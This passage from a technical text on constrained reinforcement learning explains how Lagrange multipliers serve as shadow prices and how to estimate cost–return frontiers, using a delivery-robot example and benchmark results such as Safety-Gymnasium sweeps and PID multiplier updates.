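Ties like the one at $\lambda = 0.5$ also occur outside the robot example. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the right multipliers give no guidance on what to do. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

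Each site has its own multiplier, which acts as a reward for time spent there. If both are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base at every opportunity. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. At the correct values, 1 and 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal for the combined reward, including one that never visits the second site.

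Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. They expect this to be common because constrained problems often need a policy that randomises, while a problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that doesn't. Whenever the solution has to randomise, some policy that doesn't randomise must therefore achieve the same Lagrangian value at the right multiplier.

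Their remedy is to make $\lambda$ an input to the policy, as if it were part of the state. During training, the developer samples many values of $\lambda$ and trains one network to maximise the combined reward for each, which amounts to a multiplier sweep within that network. In operation, the network's weights stay fixed, but $\lambda$ rises after each stretch in which the cost was above the budget and falls after each stretch in which it was below.

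With a budget of 6, the delivery robot would start at $\lambda = 0$ with the fast policy. Its 10 collisions are 4 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises until it passes 0.5. The robot then switches to the moderate policy, whose 2 collisions are 4 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls at the same rate it rose. The robot alternates between the two policies and averages 6 collisions and 18 points, while $\lambda$ stays around 0.5, the shadow price. To draw a frontier, the developer can run the same network in simulation at each budget and record the average cost, return and $\lambda$.

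Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability 1, under conditions that include strict feasibility and an optimal policy for each $\lambda$. The return falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier update and $B$ bounds how far any single step can deviate from a requirement. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of behaviour, so it doesn't cover a policy deployed with $\lambda$ frozen at some moment. In their main experiment, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements. However, the agent had no other reward to maximise, so the experiment doesn't test how close the return comes to the frontier.

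Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) do compare performance in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*. They train a single policy that switches off cells in a mobile phone network to save energy while limiting the share of users with degraded service. They found that evenly spread values of $\lambda$ are a poor training set, because they need not correspond to evenly spread service levels. (For the delivery robot, every value from 0.5 to 3 leads to the same 2 collisions.) Their method instead samples service targets evenly and keeps a table, updated during training, of the $\lambda$ that achieves each one. The single policy saved about as much energy as three policies trained separately for three targets.

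The training algorithm divides the energy and service signals by their standard deviations before weighing them, so the effective weight on service is $\lambda\sigma_E/\sigma_C$, and $\lambda$ itself is not a shadow price. A developer who reported $\lambda$ without converting it would give the manager a number in the wrong units. The rescaling doesn't matter for staying within the budget, because the feedback loop corrects $\lambda$ using measured service.

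### Sweeping the budget

In a budget sweep, the developer fixes a list of budgets and solves the constrained problem afresh for each. The usual procedure alternates policy updates with an update of the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, a budget of 6 and a current cost of 10, one update raises $\lambda$ by 0.04. At the end of each run, the developer has a policy, its measured cost and return, and a final $\lambda$ as a candidate price. This approach is appealing because the points land near the budgets the decision-maker asked about. But according to the documentation of OmniSafe, another library of safe-learning algorithms, a large starting $\lambda$ or learning rate in Lagrangian methods can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to violations. Settings that work at a budget of 10 may need retuning at 2, which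 adds runs.

*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, includes a budget sweep. It limits motor power to 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 or 144 per episode and trains two algorithms, CPO and CUP, with three seeds per limit, for 24 runs. With CPO, the two stricter limits gave lower reward than the two looser ones, as expected, but with CUP the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing. Under the strictest limit, both algorithms produced policies that exceeded it, so plotting those policies at 4.32 would show a return that no policy had earned within that budget. A budget sweep should therefore plot the cost each policy incurred.

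A true frontier can't fall as the budget grows, so a drop in measured return comes from training or chance. The developer can repair such a drop without new runs by plotting, at each budget, the best return among all policies whose measured cost is within that budget, whichever budget they were trained for. The CUP result may have another cause, because playing accuracy is not quite the same as return.

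The neighbouring points also give a check on each final $\lambda$. On a concave frontier, a valid multiplier is at most the slope of the line to the next point on the left and at least the slope of the line to the next point on the right. For the robot at 2 collisions, with neighbours at 0 and 4, $\lambda$ must lie between 0.5 and 3. A value outside such a range means at least one of the runs has not converged.

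Ties also make the last saved policy unreliable. At a budget of 6, $\lambda$ can keep oscillating around 0.5, and the last policy may be the moderate one, the fast one or something in between. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that, in general, the policy at an arbitrary iteration of such a run isn't guaranteed to be near-optimal. Choosing at random among all the policies from a long run would recover the optimum, but storing them all is impractical when each is a neural network.

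### Mixing two neighbours

Two stored policies are often enough. Suppose the policies on either side of the target budget have costs $c_1 < d < c_2$. The robot draws the costlier one before each trip with probability

$$p = \frac{d - c_1}{c_2 - c_1}.$$

The rewards and shadow prices between the moderate and fast policies can be computed without another training run. For $d = 6$, $p = (6-2)/(10-2) = 1/2$, which is the even mixture that earns 18 points. For $d = 4$, the robot drives fast on a quarter of its trips and earns 17 points. At any budget strictly between the two policies' costs, the shadow price is the slope of the line joining them, 0.5, whether the budget is tightened or relaxed.

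If the sweep missed a better policy between the two, the line is only a lower bound on the frontier. The multipliers give an upper bound. Suppose the developer found the moderate policy at $\lambda = 2$ and the fast one at $\lambda = 0.2$, with no runs in between. If each policy is optimal for its multiplier, the Lagrangian inequality limits the return at a budget of 6 to at most $16 + 2\times 4 = 24$ using the moderate policy and $20 - 0.2\times 4 = 19.2$ using the fast one. The line gives 18 at that budget, so the frontier lies between 18 and 19.2, and the developer can decide whether a gain of at most 1.2 points is worth another run.

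Some managers will object to a robot that chooses at random whether to drive in the way that causes five times as many collisions. Mixing meets the budget on average, but each pedestrian still encounters either a fast robot or a moderate one. If the manager rules out mixing, the developer has to train a policy that behaves in an intermediate way on every trip.

### One policy that takes the budget as an input

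A network can also take the budget as an input and learn a different behaviour for each value. Bohez and colleagues did this early on with their four-legged robot. They swapped the usual roles, minimising power subject to a minimum target speed, and made the policy, its value estimates and its multiplier depend on that target. They trained a single network on targets from 0 to 0.5 metres per second, and it kept the robot's speed within 0.05 of every target they tested in that range. At 0.6, just outside the range, the robot fell short of the target and its power use more than doubled, from 361 watts at 0.5 to 774.

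The network hit its targets inefficiently, though. Bohez and colleagues also trained separate policies for individual speeds, and these used less power at every speed that the two sets share:

| Target speed (m/s) | Separate policies (W) | One conditioned policy (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 127 | 142 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 175 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 188 |
| 0.4 | 133 | 253 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 361 |

They suggest that different speeds need different gaits, and that their fairly simple network could not learn them all. This greatly affects the shadow price. Increasing the speed from 0.4 to 0.5 appears to take 108 extra watts on the conditioned curve and 10 on the separate one. The second figure is rough because the separate curve is noisy (it falls between 0.1 and 0.3), but a manager who relied on the first could badly overestimate the power needed for the extra speed.

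Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to cover a range of budgets after collecting data at only a few. Their method, CCPO, has two modules. The first, versatile value estimation, learns how much reward and how much cost will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$ under budget $d$. It assumes that each of these quantities splits into two parts:

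$$Q(s,a\mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d).$$

The features $\psi$ describe the situation and don't depend on the budget, so data from every training budget helps in learning them. Only the vector $z(d)$ has to be interpolated to new budgets. If $z$ is close to a polynomial in $d$, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with more evenly spaced training budgets. This assumption suits smooth frontiers, but at a kink, where the best behaviour can change abruptly, a low-degree polynomial will tend to smooth over the change.

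The second module, conditioned variational inference, uses these estimates to improve the policy at any budget, including those without data. For each budget it computes a target distribution over actions,

$$q(a\mid s,d) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid d) - \lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a\mid d)}{\tau_d}\right),$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost estimates. A small convex problem sets $\lambda_d$ and $\tau_d$ so that the estimated cost fits the budget and $q$ stays close to the old policy. The network then learns to imitate $q$ for many budgets at once. A multiplier therefore exists for every budget, but it belongs to a single improvement step that can't move far from the current policy. It approximates the shadow price only if training has converged and the estimates are accurate.

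Yao and colleagues trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at budgets from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. In the tasks, simulated robots run or circle inside boundaries. One comparison method added the budget to the state of a standard constrained algorithm. Another blended the outputs of the two policies with the nearest training budgets. The table gives the average cost above budget at budgets not used in training.

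| Task | CCPO | Budget added to state (SAC-based) | Blended outputs (TRPO-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

CCPO had the smallest excess of the three on every task except Ant-Run, where blending had almost no excess but earned about 8% less reward. Without the first module, the excess on Drone-Circle rose from 0.47 to 7.74 and the reward fell by a third.

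Unlike mixing, blending combines two policies at every step, and a drone that steers halfway between two sensible manoeuvres may be doing something neither policy would do. For budgets between the training ones, mixing would have used the same weights as probabilities for picking one policy per episode, and the drone's expected cost would have been the weighted average of the two policies' costs. CCPO with three training budgets had an average excess of 0.69, against 12.49 for blending with six. This does not show that CCPO is more efficient than mixing, because Yao and colleagues did not run that comparison.

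Their measure of error is also incomplete for drawing a frontier, because it counts only cost above the budget. A policy that uses only 30 of a budget of 60 gets a perfect score, even though its return may be well below $V(60)$.

Several methods do the same from logged data alone. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a network, CDT, to predict the next action given a target return and a target cost, and reports that the actual cost follows the target closely. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested CDT on more tasks with progressively lower target costs. It worked on five running and swimming tasks and two circling tasks. On eight navigation tasks it exceeded the budget whatever the target. In one of them, lowering the target from 25 to 5 left the actual cost at about 40. Their explanation is that the logs contain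 no examples of the low-cost, high-return behaviour requested.

Newer systems meet the limit more often. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains as few as two policies, switches between them to suit the limit, and meets it on 34 of 38 tasks. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) meets a limit of 10 on 36 of 38 tasks, and compares limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. But a policy can stay under a limit without reaching the frontier at that limit, and three limits give only two estimates of the frontier's slope.

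Other recent designs give the network the remaining budget at each moment. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) rules out actions that the remaining budget can't cover. It doesn't use Lagrange multipliers, so it produces no shadow price. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a multiplier that rises after any episode that goes over budget. This lowered the average cost in all five of their environments, but also lowered the final return in four. Their multiplier weighs only the predicted cost of the next action, so it isn't the slope of the frontier either, and they note that their method doesn't guarantee that the budget will hold.

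### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training runs | Coverage of the curve | Price at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier sweep | One per value of $\lambda$ and seed | Corners only | Yes; neighbouring values of $\lambda$ bracket both prices at a kink |
| Budget sweep | One per budget and seed | The chosen budgets, if training converges | Final $\lambda$, after a check against neighbouring slopes |
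| Mixing | None beyond the two policies | Everything between them | Slope of the line |
| Policy with $\lambda$ as input | One per seed, plus simulated operation at each budget | Any budget that the trained range of $\lambda$ can reach | Average $\lambda$, unless training rescales the signals |
| Policy with the budget as input | One per seed, sometimes with data from several budgets | Any budget in the trained range, often below the true frontier | Usually only the slope of the fitted curve |

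A developer can combine these methods. A network that takes the budget as an input can show roughly where the return starts to fall steeply. Once the manager has a candidate budget, separate runs at that budget and on either side of it give shadow prices for tightening and relaxing it, and mixing the trained policies fills in the budgets between those three. With ten seeds each, the network and the three budgets take 40 runs, while a sweep of twenty budgets takes 200.

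## Measured frontiers in benchmark tasks

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports multiplier sweeps on four navigation tasks. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds four running tasks and plots a frontier for all eight.

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat surface. In Circle, it earns reward for circling quickly around a centre point and incurs cost for leaving a bounded area. In Goal, it has to drive past hazards to a target, and in Push it has to push a box to the target. In Button, it has to press the right one of several buttons while some of the obstacles move. In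 the running tasks, the simulated bodies Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can, and the cost is the number of steps on which they exceed a speed limit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a cost of 400 means speeding 40% of the time.

Every run trained a policy with PPO for 35 million steps. Of the 2,480 runs, 2,000 were for the sweep, which used 25 multipliers and ten seeds on each task. The other 480 compared three ways of setting $\lambda$ at two budgets per task. The first fixes $\lambda$ at the value where the sweep's cost curve crosses the budget. The second is the usual gradient update. The third is a PID update, a method from control engineering, which also responds directly to how far the current cost exceeds the budget.

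Each run took about 23 core-hours, for a total of about 57,000. Measuring one task's frontier took 250 runs and 5,750 core-hours, or about 15 days on a 16-core machine. A company that already has a good simulator could do this before deploying a robot, though perhaps not every time it changes the robot's software.

### Three shapes

In Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond that. It resembles the delivery robot's frontier, and a manager who saw it would probably look first at budgets near 20.

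Button's curve is close to a straight line, so the shadow price is about the same at every budget and the curve has no natural stopping point. A manager has to decide whether avoiding a unit of cost is worth losing that much reward.

Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again. The second steep section is inconsistent with a concave frontier, whose slope never rises as the budget grows. If the curve is not concave, a developer can get more reward at the same average cost by mixing policies from either side of the flatter section.

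The study's results give a rough idea of how much mixing policies could improve returns at the same cost. Hopper policies trained with the gradient update for a budget of 25 averaged 1,683 points at a cost of 24.5. Those trained with a fixed multiplier meant for a budget of 400 averaged 1,980 points at a cost of 429. Randomly choosing a policy of the second kind in 82% of episodes and one of the first kind in the rest would give a cost of about 358 and a return of about 1,927. The policies that Spoor and colleagues trained with the gradient update for a budget of 400 had the same cost of 358 but scored only 1,683. The comparison is uncertain because the 1,980 figure has a standard deviation of 623, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

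It is tempting to conclude that Hopper has a non-convex frontier if nobody mixes policies. A multiplier sweep can't establish that. With perfect training, a sweep never puts a point inside a dent, because for every $\lambda$ some policy at the edge of the dent scores higher on the combined reward. The sweep would jump straight across. Points inside the dent must therefore come from imperfect training or from the way the researchers processed the results, and the data leave several possibilities open:

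- Some runs may have settled on a mediocre way of hopping. PPO improves a policy in small steps, and a faster gait may lie on the far side of many falls.
- Each plotted point averages ten seeds. If some of them learn to run fast and others keep falling over, the average has a middling cost and a poor return. Such failures can be extreme. With a fixed multiplier for a budget of 25, Ant averaged −2,602 points with a standard deviation of 6,697, while both automatic updates averaged over 3,300.
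- The researchers smoothed the curves. They suspect smoothing over noisy seeds of causing a related oddity in Hopper and Push, where the return briefly falls as the allowed cost rises.
- Training discounted future rewards and costs by 0.99 per step, while the returns in the results are totals over whole episodes. A policy that is best for the discounted sums need not be best for the totals.

Plotting each seed's final policy separately, before smoothing, would help show whether a dent in the measured frontier comes from failed training. If the best seeds lie on a concave curve and the rest lie well below it, failed training is the cause.

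### Average prices between two budgets

The multiplier that met a budget of 25 ranged from 0.73 in Push to 4.33 in Button. The training code rescaled the reward and cost gradients against each other, so these values aren't shadow prices. Shadow prices must be calculated from the measured returns and costs.

Take Goal with the gradient update. At the tighter of two budgets, the policies earned 6.62 points at a cost of 9.06, and at the looser one they earned 22.83 points at a cost of 25.52. The average price between them is

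$$\frac{22.83 - 6.62}{25.52 - 9.06} = \frac{16.21}{16.46} \approx 0.98,$$

or about one point of return per unit of cost. In Circle, the same method earned about the same return at a cost of 9.61 as at 19.94, so the average price was roughly zero. Tightening the budget removed 71% of the return in Goal and almost nothing in Circle, although the two tasks share a robot and a customary limit of 25.

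The Circle result is hard to reconcile with the Circle curve, which is supposed to be steep below a cost of 20. The smoothed curve may be inaccurate there. It gives a cost of 25 for a fixed multiplier of 0.8, but when Spoor and colleagues trained policies with that multiplier, the cost was 4.75, with a standard deviation of 3.93, a difference of about 20 units, which is as wide as the entire steep region.

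For the running tasks, the two budgets were 25 and 400. The table gives the results for the gradient update, with standard deviations.

| Task | Return at budget 25 | Return at budget 400 | Measured costs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 ± 38 | 1,683 ± 141 | 24.5 and 357.8 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 3,128 ± 77 | 3,400 ± 418 | 22.6 and 381.7 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 ± 541 | 2,940 ± 534 | 22.3 and 315.4 | 0.66 |
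| Ant | 3,387 ± 23 | 2,727 ± 1,055 | 27.8 and 323.5 | −2.2 |

In every row, the difference between the two returns is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. The standard deviations describe the spread of results, and an average over ten seeds is more precise than a single run. If the spread in Walker2d is entirely between seeds, the shadow price of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.37, before allowing for any uncertainty in the costs. The shadow price is therefore probably positive, but these results can't establish much more about it.

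Ant's negative price is impossible on a true frontier, because any policy that meets the tight budget also meets the loose one. The PID update also gave a negative price, scoring 3,332 points at the tight budget and 2,204 at the loose one. If a developer plots the tight-budget policies at both budgets, the estimated price becomes zero, although better training at the loose budget of 400 might reveal a positive one.

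Even so, the table shows that allowing these robots to break the speed limit on about a third of their steps, instead of about one in forty, increased their return by at most 9% with this method. A developer who looked only at the number 400 might have expected a much larger gain.

### Which budgets to test

Spoor and colleagues used the slopes to recommend at least two limits for each task, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter.

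| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

The customary limit of 25 isn't recommended for any of these tasks. Hopper has a third limit, 400, because its curve has a third segment. If that segment is an artefact, there is less reason to test at 400. The limits are meant for comparing algorithms under different conditions, not for judging how much speeding or how many collisions are acceptable.

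The choice of limit can change which algorithm performs best. In HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, all three methods met the limit and the PID update had the highest return. At 400, the fixed multiplier had the highest return, with 4,089 points against 3,366 for PID. In Ant, PID was the best method that met the limit of 25, and the gradient update was the best at 400. In Goal at 25, all three averages were slightly or substantially over the limit. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the standard deviations are large. A benchmark with a single limit, such as *CRAX* by Tomilin and colleagues, could not detect such reversals.

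Spoor and colleagues also warn that a steep slope means the safety requirement greatly reduces return, not that the task is hard to learn. The two are easy to confuse when only the return of a constrained policy is available.

### Curves that depend on the algorithm

The frontier $V(d)$ is a property of the task, but a measured frontier also depends on the algorithm that produced the policies. In the study's first version, the gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier in Circle and Goal and beat it in Button and Push. The researchers attribute this to training following a very different path when $\lambda$ changes along the way. A sweep over fixed multipliers in Button or Push therefore underestimates what the same robot and basic algorithm can do.

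Switching to a different algorithm changes the curve more. Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle sweep with SAC, which reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns only from fresh data. They used 15 multipliers and five seeds and call the results preliminary. The SAC curve had a different shape, so a manager shown it would see different shadow prices for the same robot and task. PPO achieved the better trade-off. *SHAPO* (2026), which modifies the policy update of existing algorithms, reports better trade-offs between return and cost than the unmodified versions in every setting it tested.

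A sweep of cost limits can also fail to produce a frontier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a simulated racing car on a track with eight concrete barricades, where each step in contact with a barrier had a cost of 1. At a limit of 25, one of their Lagrangian methods averaged a cost of 40.7. They then tried limits of 15 and 35 with one seed, and tightening the limit widened the gap between the limit and the actual cost. The slope between such points isn't a shadow price, because the limit wasn't controlling the policy.

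In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) varied a parameter called the safety bias, $\beta$, rather than a multiplier or a budget. Their method aims for zero cost. Before each update, it estimates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. The update must achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction and can use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. For values of $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the reward and safety of the resulting policies lay close to a straight line, with higher values giving more safety and less reward.

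The safety axis of that plot is the share of episodes with zero cost, so the slope is the reward lost per extra percentage point of such episodes. A developer can't convert this into reward lost per collision avoided, because an episode with one collision counts the same as an episode with fifty. The slope might be the more useful measure for a delivery company that has to file a report after any trip with an incident, but it would be misleading for one that pays for each damaged object.

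There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the line is the task's frontier. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and exact updates, every $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost. So with unlimited ideal training, the line would shrink to a point. They measured how far each setting had got after 20 million steps, and when they trained for more than twice as long on one further task, both reward and safety kept improving.

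They describe the method as not overly sensitive to $\beta$, but one of their comparisons suggests otherwise. For a variant with learned value estimates, they report a "safe reward", which counts the return of clean episodes and treats all others as zero. In a Goal task with a car-like robot, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.80 increased the share of clean episodes from 40% to 62%, with standard deviations of about 7 points, but reduced the safe reward from 5.9 ± 0.9 to 2.3 ± 0.35.

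Wagner and colleagues argue against choosing a positive cost limit when any violation would be catastrophic. They ran four older algorithms at limits of 0 and 15 and concluded that the looser limit can reduce safety considerably without a matching gain in reward, but the results are more mixed than that. In Circle with the car, raising the limit reduced C-TRPO's share of episodes without a violation from 97% to 69%, while its safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11. TRPO-Lagrangian's share fell from 81% to 44%, and its safe reward fell from 11 to 6.8. Safe reward is also a poor measure of what a looser limit gains, because it discards all the return from episodes with a violation, and a looser limit makes those episodes more common.

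### One limit for every task

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) scaled the limit with the task's difficulty, from 5 for running to 40 for Button, then repeated their experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. They mainly studied how to learn a constraint from comparisons between pairs of episodes, but for reference they also trained PPO-Lagrangian, the gradient-updated method, on the true costs. Its results at the two limits give an average price for five tasks.

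| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at limit 20 | Measured costs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 35 | 4.77 ± 0.67 | 1.81 | 36.2 and 19.8 | 0.18 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 ± 1.06 | 2.62 | 38.3 and 18.5 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 ± 124 | 2,803 | 4.8 and 20.8 | 11.5 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 ± 142 | 3,075 | 4.9 and 19.5 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 ± 210 | 6,248 | 5.0 and 19.7 | 25 |

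A limit of 20 reduced the return by 62% in Push and by 71% in Button. In the running tasks, raising the limit to 20, four times its usual value, increased the return by at most 7%. The shadow prices in the running tasks look larger only because the returns there are in the thousands.

Li and colleagues write that returns in Push and Button fell to near zero for all methods, which made the methods indistinguishable. This is somewhat overstated, because PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its return in Push and 29% in Button while meeting the limit of 20 in both tasks. The limit was therefore strict but achievable. But their broader point holds up well. The same limit had almost no effect in Walker2d and removed most of the return in Button, and only measurements at a second limit revealed the difference.

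Goal's usual limit was already 20, so the test gives no price for it, but it does provide a check on the earlier study's price of 0.98. A straight line between Spoor and colleagues' two results gives a return of about 18 at a cost of 20.7. Li and colleagues measured 23.5 ± 1.14 at that cost, which is more than the earlier study obtained at 25.5. If both sets of results describe the same frontier, the price is about 1.45 between costs of 9 and 21 and close to zero above that. A manager who relied on the average of 0.98 would then overestimate the return lost by tightening a budget from 25 to 21 and underestimate the return lost by tightening it further.

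The two studies agree less well on Walker2d. Spoor and colleagues' fixed-multiplier runs earned 2,669 ± 61 points at a cost of 3.0, and their gradient-updated runs earned 3,128 ± 77 at 22.6, for an average price of about 23 points per unit of cost. Li and colleagues' price over nearly the same range is 1.2. The frontier might rise very steeply between costs of 3 and 5, where only Spoor and colleagues have a data point. The fixed-multiplier runs may also have trained badly, in which case most of the price of 23 reflects poor learning rather than the speed limit.

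## Errors in estimated prices and frontiers

Calculating a price from returns and costs requires policies trained at two or more budgets, and for Walker2d two studies gave prices as far apart as 23 and 1.2. Reading $\lambda$ from a training log is easier, but the logged value is often in the wrong units, and it may be recorded when $\lambda$ is far from the value it oscillates around. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, calls $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation", which is right in principle for a fully trained policy on a concave frontier.

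### Rescaled multipliers

A large $\lambda$ makes the policy updates large, which can destabilise training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the updates to a consistent size by weighting reward and cost with $1-u$ and $u$, where $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. They also propose a second adjustment, a factor $\beta$ that balances the two gradients (the directions in which changing the network's parameters raises return or cost fastest). The policy then moves along

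$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|\nabla J_R\|}{\|\nabla J_C\|}.$$

Since $1-u = 1/(1+\lambda)$, this equals

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(\nabla J_R - \lambda\beta\,\nabla J_C\big).$$

The fraction in front changes the length of the step but not its direction. The bracket is the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian with $\lambda\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, so the weight on cost in real units (points of reward per unit of cost) is $\lambda\beta$.

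Suppose the delivery robot's reward gradient has length 2 and its cost gradient has length 8, so $\beta = 0.25$. A logged $\lambda$ of 2 then corresponds to a weight of 0.5, which is the true shadow price at a budget of 6. A manager who read the logged 2 as the shadow price would think that avoiding each collision sacrifices 2,000 points, when it actually sacrifices 500. If the cost gradient's length shrinks to 4 later in training, $\beta$ doubles, and the same logged 2 corresponds to a weight of 1.

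Stooke and colleagues introduced $\beta$ so that one set of training settings would work on many tasks. They tested it by multiplying the rewards of a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the shadow price ten times as large. With $\beta$, training and the logged multiplier $\lambda$ followed nearly the same course at all three scales, even though the shadow prices at the smallest and largest scales differed by a factor of 100.

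In the ideal case, the logged $\lambda$ contains no information about the price. Once training has converged, the bracket is zero, so $\nabla J_R = \lambda\beta\,\nabla J_C$. Taking the length of both sides and substituting the definition of $\beta$ gives $\lambda = 1$, whatever the task or budget. Real gradients are estimated from samples, so their lengths include sampling noise, which is probably why $\lambda$ settles elsewhere in practice. Spoor and colleagues used this rescaling in all their runs, and the multipliers they matched to their budgets ranged from 0.07 for Hopper at 400 to 7.95 for Button at 10. To convert such values to prices, a developer needs $\beta$ from the same updates. Averaging the product $\lambda\beta$ over late training is safer than multiplying separate averages, because $\lambda$ and $\beta$ can drift together.

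Common libraries rescale the advantages instead. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, and PPO-Lagrangian computes one advantage for reward and one for cost. When standardisation is on, OmniSafe subtracts the mean from both but divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation, $\sigma_R$. FSRL, another library for safe learning, divides each by its own standard deviation by default. Multiplying through by $\sigma_R$ recovers the weight on cost in real units.

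| Code | Reward side | Cost side | Weight on cost in real units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues, with $\beta$ | Unchanged | Multiplied by $\beta$ | $\lambda\beta$ |
| OmniSafe | Divided by $\sigma_R$ | Centred only | $\lambda\sigma_R$ |
| FSRL | Divided by $\sigma_R$ | Divided by $\sigma_C$ | $\lambda\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ |

With $\sigma_R = 0.5$ and $\sigma_C = 0.1$, a logged $\lambda$ of 2 means a weight of 1 in OmniSafe and 10 in FSRL. FSRL recomputes the standard deviations for every small batch, so its conversion factor changes many times within a single update. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far, and FSRL applies it to the reward term but not to the cost term. Where clipping is active, cost therefore counts for more than the formula implies.

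SafePO has separate switches for normalising rewards and costs before they reach the algorithm. According to its documentation, normalising rewards does not always help, particularly for Hopper and Walker2d. A developer who picks the better setting for each task may therefore get multipliers in different units within one study.

### Oscillating multipliers

A multiplier in the right units can still be wrong because it may not have converged. The usual update makes $\lambda$ a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call integral control, and the policy takes time to respond to changes in $\lambda$. When the cost comes down to the budget, $\lambda$ is already too large, so the cost falls below the budget before $\lambda$ begins to fall. Stooke and colleagues showed this pattern in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, with the multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle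 behind the cost throughout training.

Because of this lag, $\lambda$ reaches its peaks and troughs when the cost crosses the budget. A developer might read the price from the logged update where the cost best matched the budget. If the delivery robot's $\lambda$ swings between 0.2 and 0.8 around the true price of 0.5, this gives a value close to 0.2 or 0.8. Averaging $\lambda$ over whole cycles works better, as long as the swings don't reach zero, where the update cuts them off.

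Stooke and colleagues' remedy was PID control, which adds two terms to the running total:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,\Delta\big).$$

Here $I$ is the accumulated excess, $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost (zero if the cost fell), and the three $K$s are settings. The $K_P$ term responds immediately to the current excess and damps the oscillation. The $K_D$ term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

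They saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillation, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes from one update to the next and the return fell. In a task where a four-legged robot walks to a goal, adding the $K_P$ term reduced most oscillations to noise level when $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high when $K_I$ was below 0.1.

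The proportional and derivative terms in a PID controller make $\lambda$ steadier but harder to read as a price. Once the cost settles at the budget, only the integral term, $K_I I$, remains. Before then, with $K_P = 0.1$ and a cost 4 above the budget, the proportional term alone would raise $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Developers who use PID should therefore log the integral term separately.

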